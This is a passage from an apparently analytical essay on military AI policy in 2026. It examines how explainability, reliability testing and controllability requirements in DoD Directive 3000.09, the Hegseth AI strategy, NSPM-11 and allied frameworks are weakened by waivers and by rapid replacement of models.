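Britain comes closest to requiring an explanation for the operator, because its principle covers outputs as well as systems and it expects designers to build in ways to understand them. But none of the quoted passages requires a system to explain a particular output to the person about to act on it. They require "appropriate" or "sufficient" understanding among "relevant" people, and each military decides what those words mean. Wood's handlers could probably meet all of these requirements. Wood approvingly quotes the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate understanding" and remarks that the directive does not explore how personnel are to acquire it.

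The strongest American wording also covers less than people often assume. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Software that helps staff draw up a target list is not obviously a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition. Under the current definition, the word "explainable" may not apply to Maven at all.

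The directive has dealt with tampering for longer than with explanation. The original 2012 version already listed supply chain problems, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. The directive also requires evidence that weapons perform reliably "under realistic conditions", according to a Department of Defense summary. This record of performance is required in addition to an explanation.

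### What is still in force

In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it he accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", and told officials to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification.

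The strategy does not repeal the ethical principles or Directive 3000.09. But both are department policy, not statute, so the board could apparently waive them. Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still dated the directive's latest update to January 2023.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, moved the emphasis from understanding to control. It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. Neither the memorandum nor the January strategy contains the word "explainable". But the memorandum is stricter on tampering than any of the texts in the table. Agencies must ensure that no company or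 adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The national security AI memorandum places accountability with commanders and heads of agencies in the chain of command, not with outside regulators, according to the introduction to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations. Commanders therefore have to answer for systems that the memorandum does not require anyone to explain to them.

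The memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for a new version of Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. Just Security described the update as pending in July. The requirement that personnel be able to explain a weapon's technology therefore remained in force after the January strategy, but only until the Pentagon revises the directive. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine approved in April envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

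Hegseth's strategy binds only the American department, so NATO's principles and JSP 936 are unchanged. The Political Declaration was never legally binding, and neither American document mentions it. The UN wording in the table comes from a provisional draft, which was not binding. The expert group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

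Hegseth's instruction in the January strategy to put the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release also undermines the alternatives to explanation. A unit that checks 50 outputs a day needs 60 days to reach the 3,000 faultless outputs that would support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the model may be replaced before then. Handlers would have the same problem, since Wood wants them involved from training onwards and each new version would behave in ways they had not yet learned. Wood and Rebera similarly argue that if developers retrain a system every few weeks, it may be obsolete before a review is finished.
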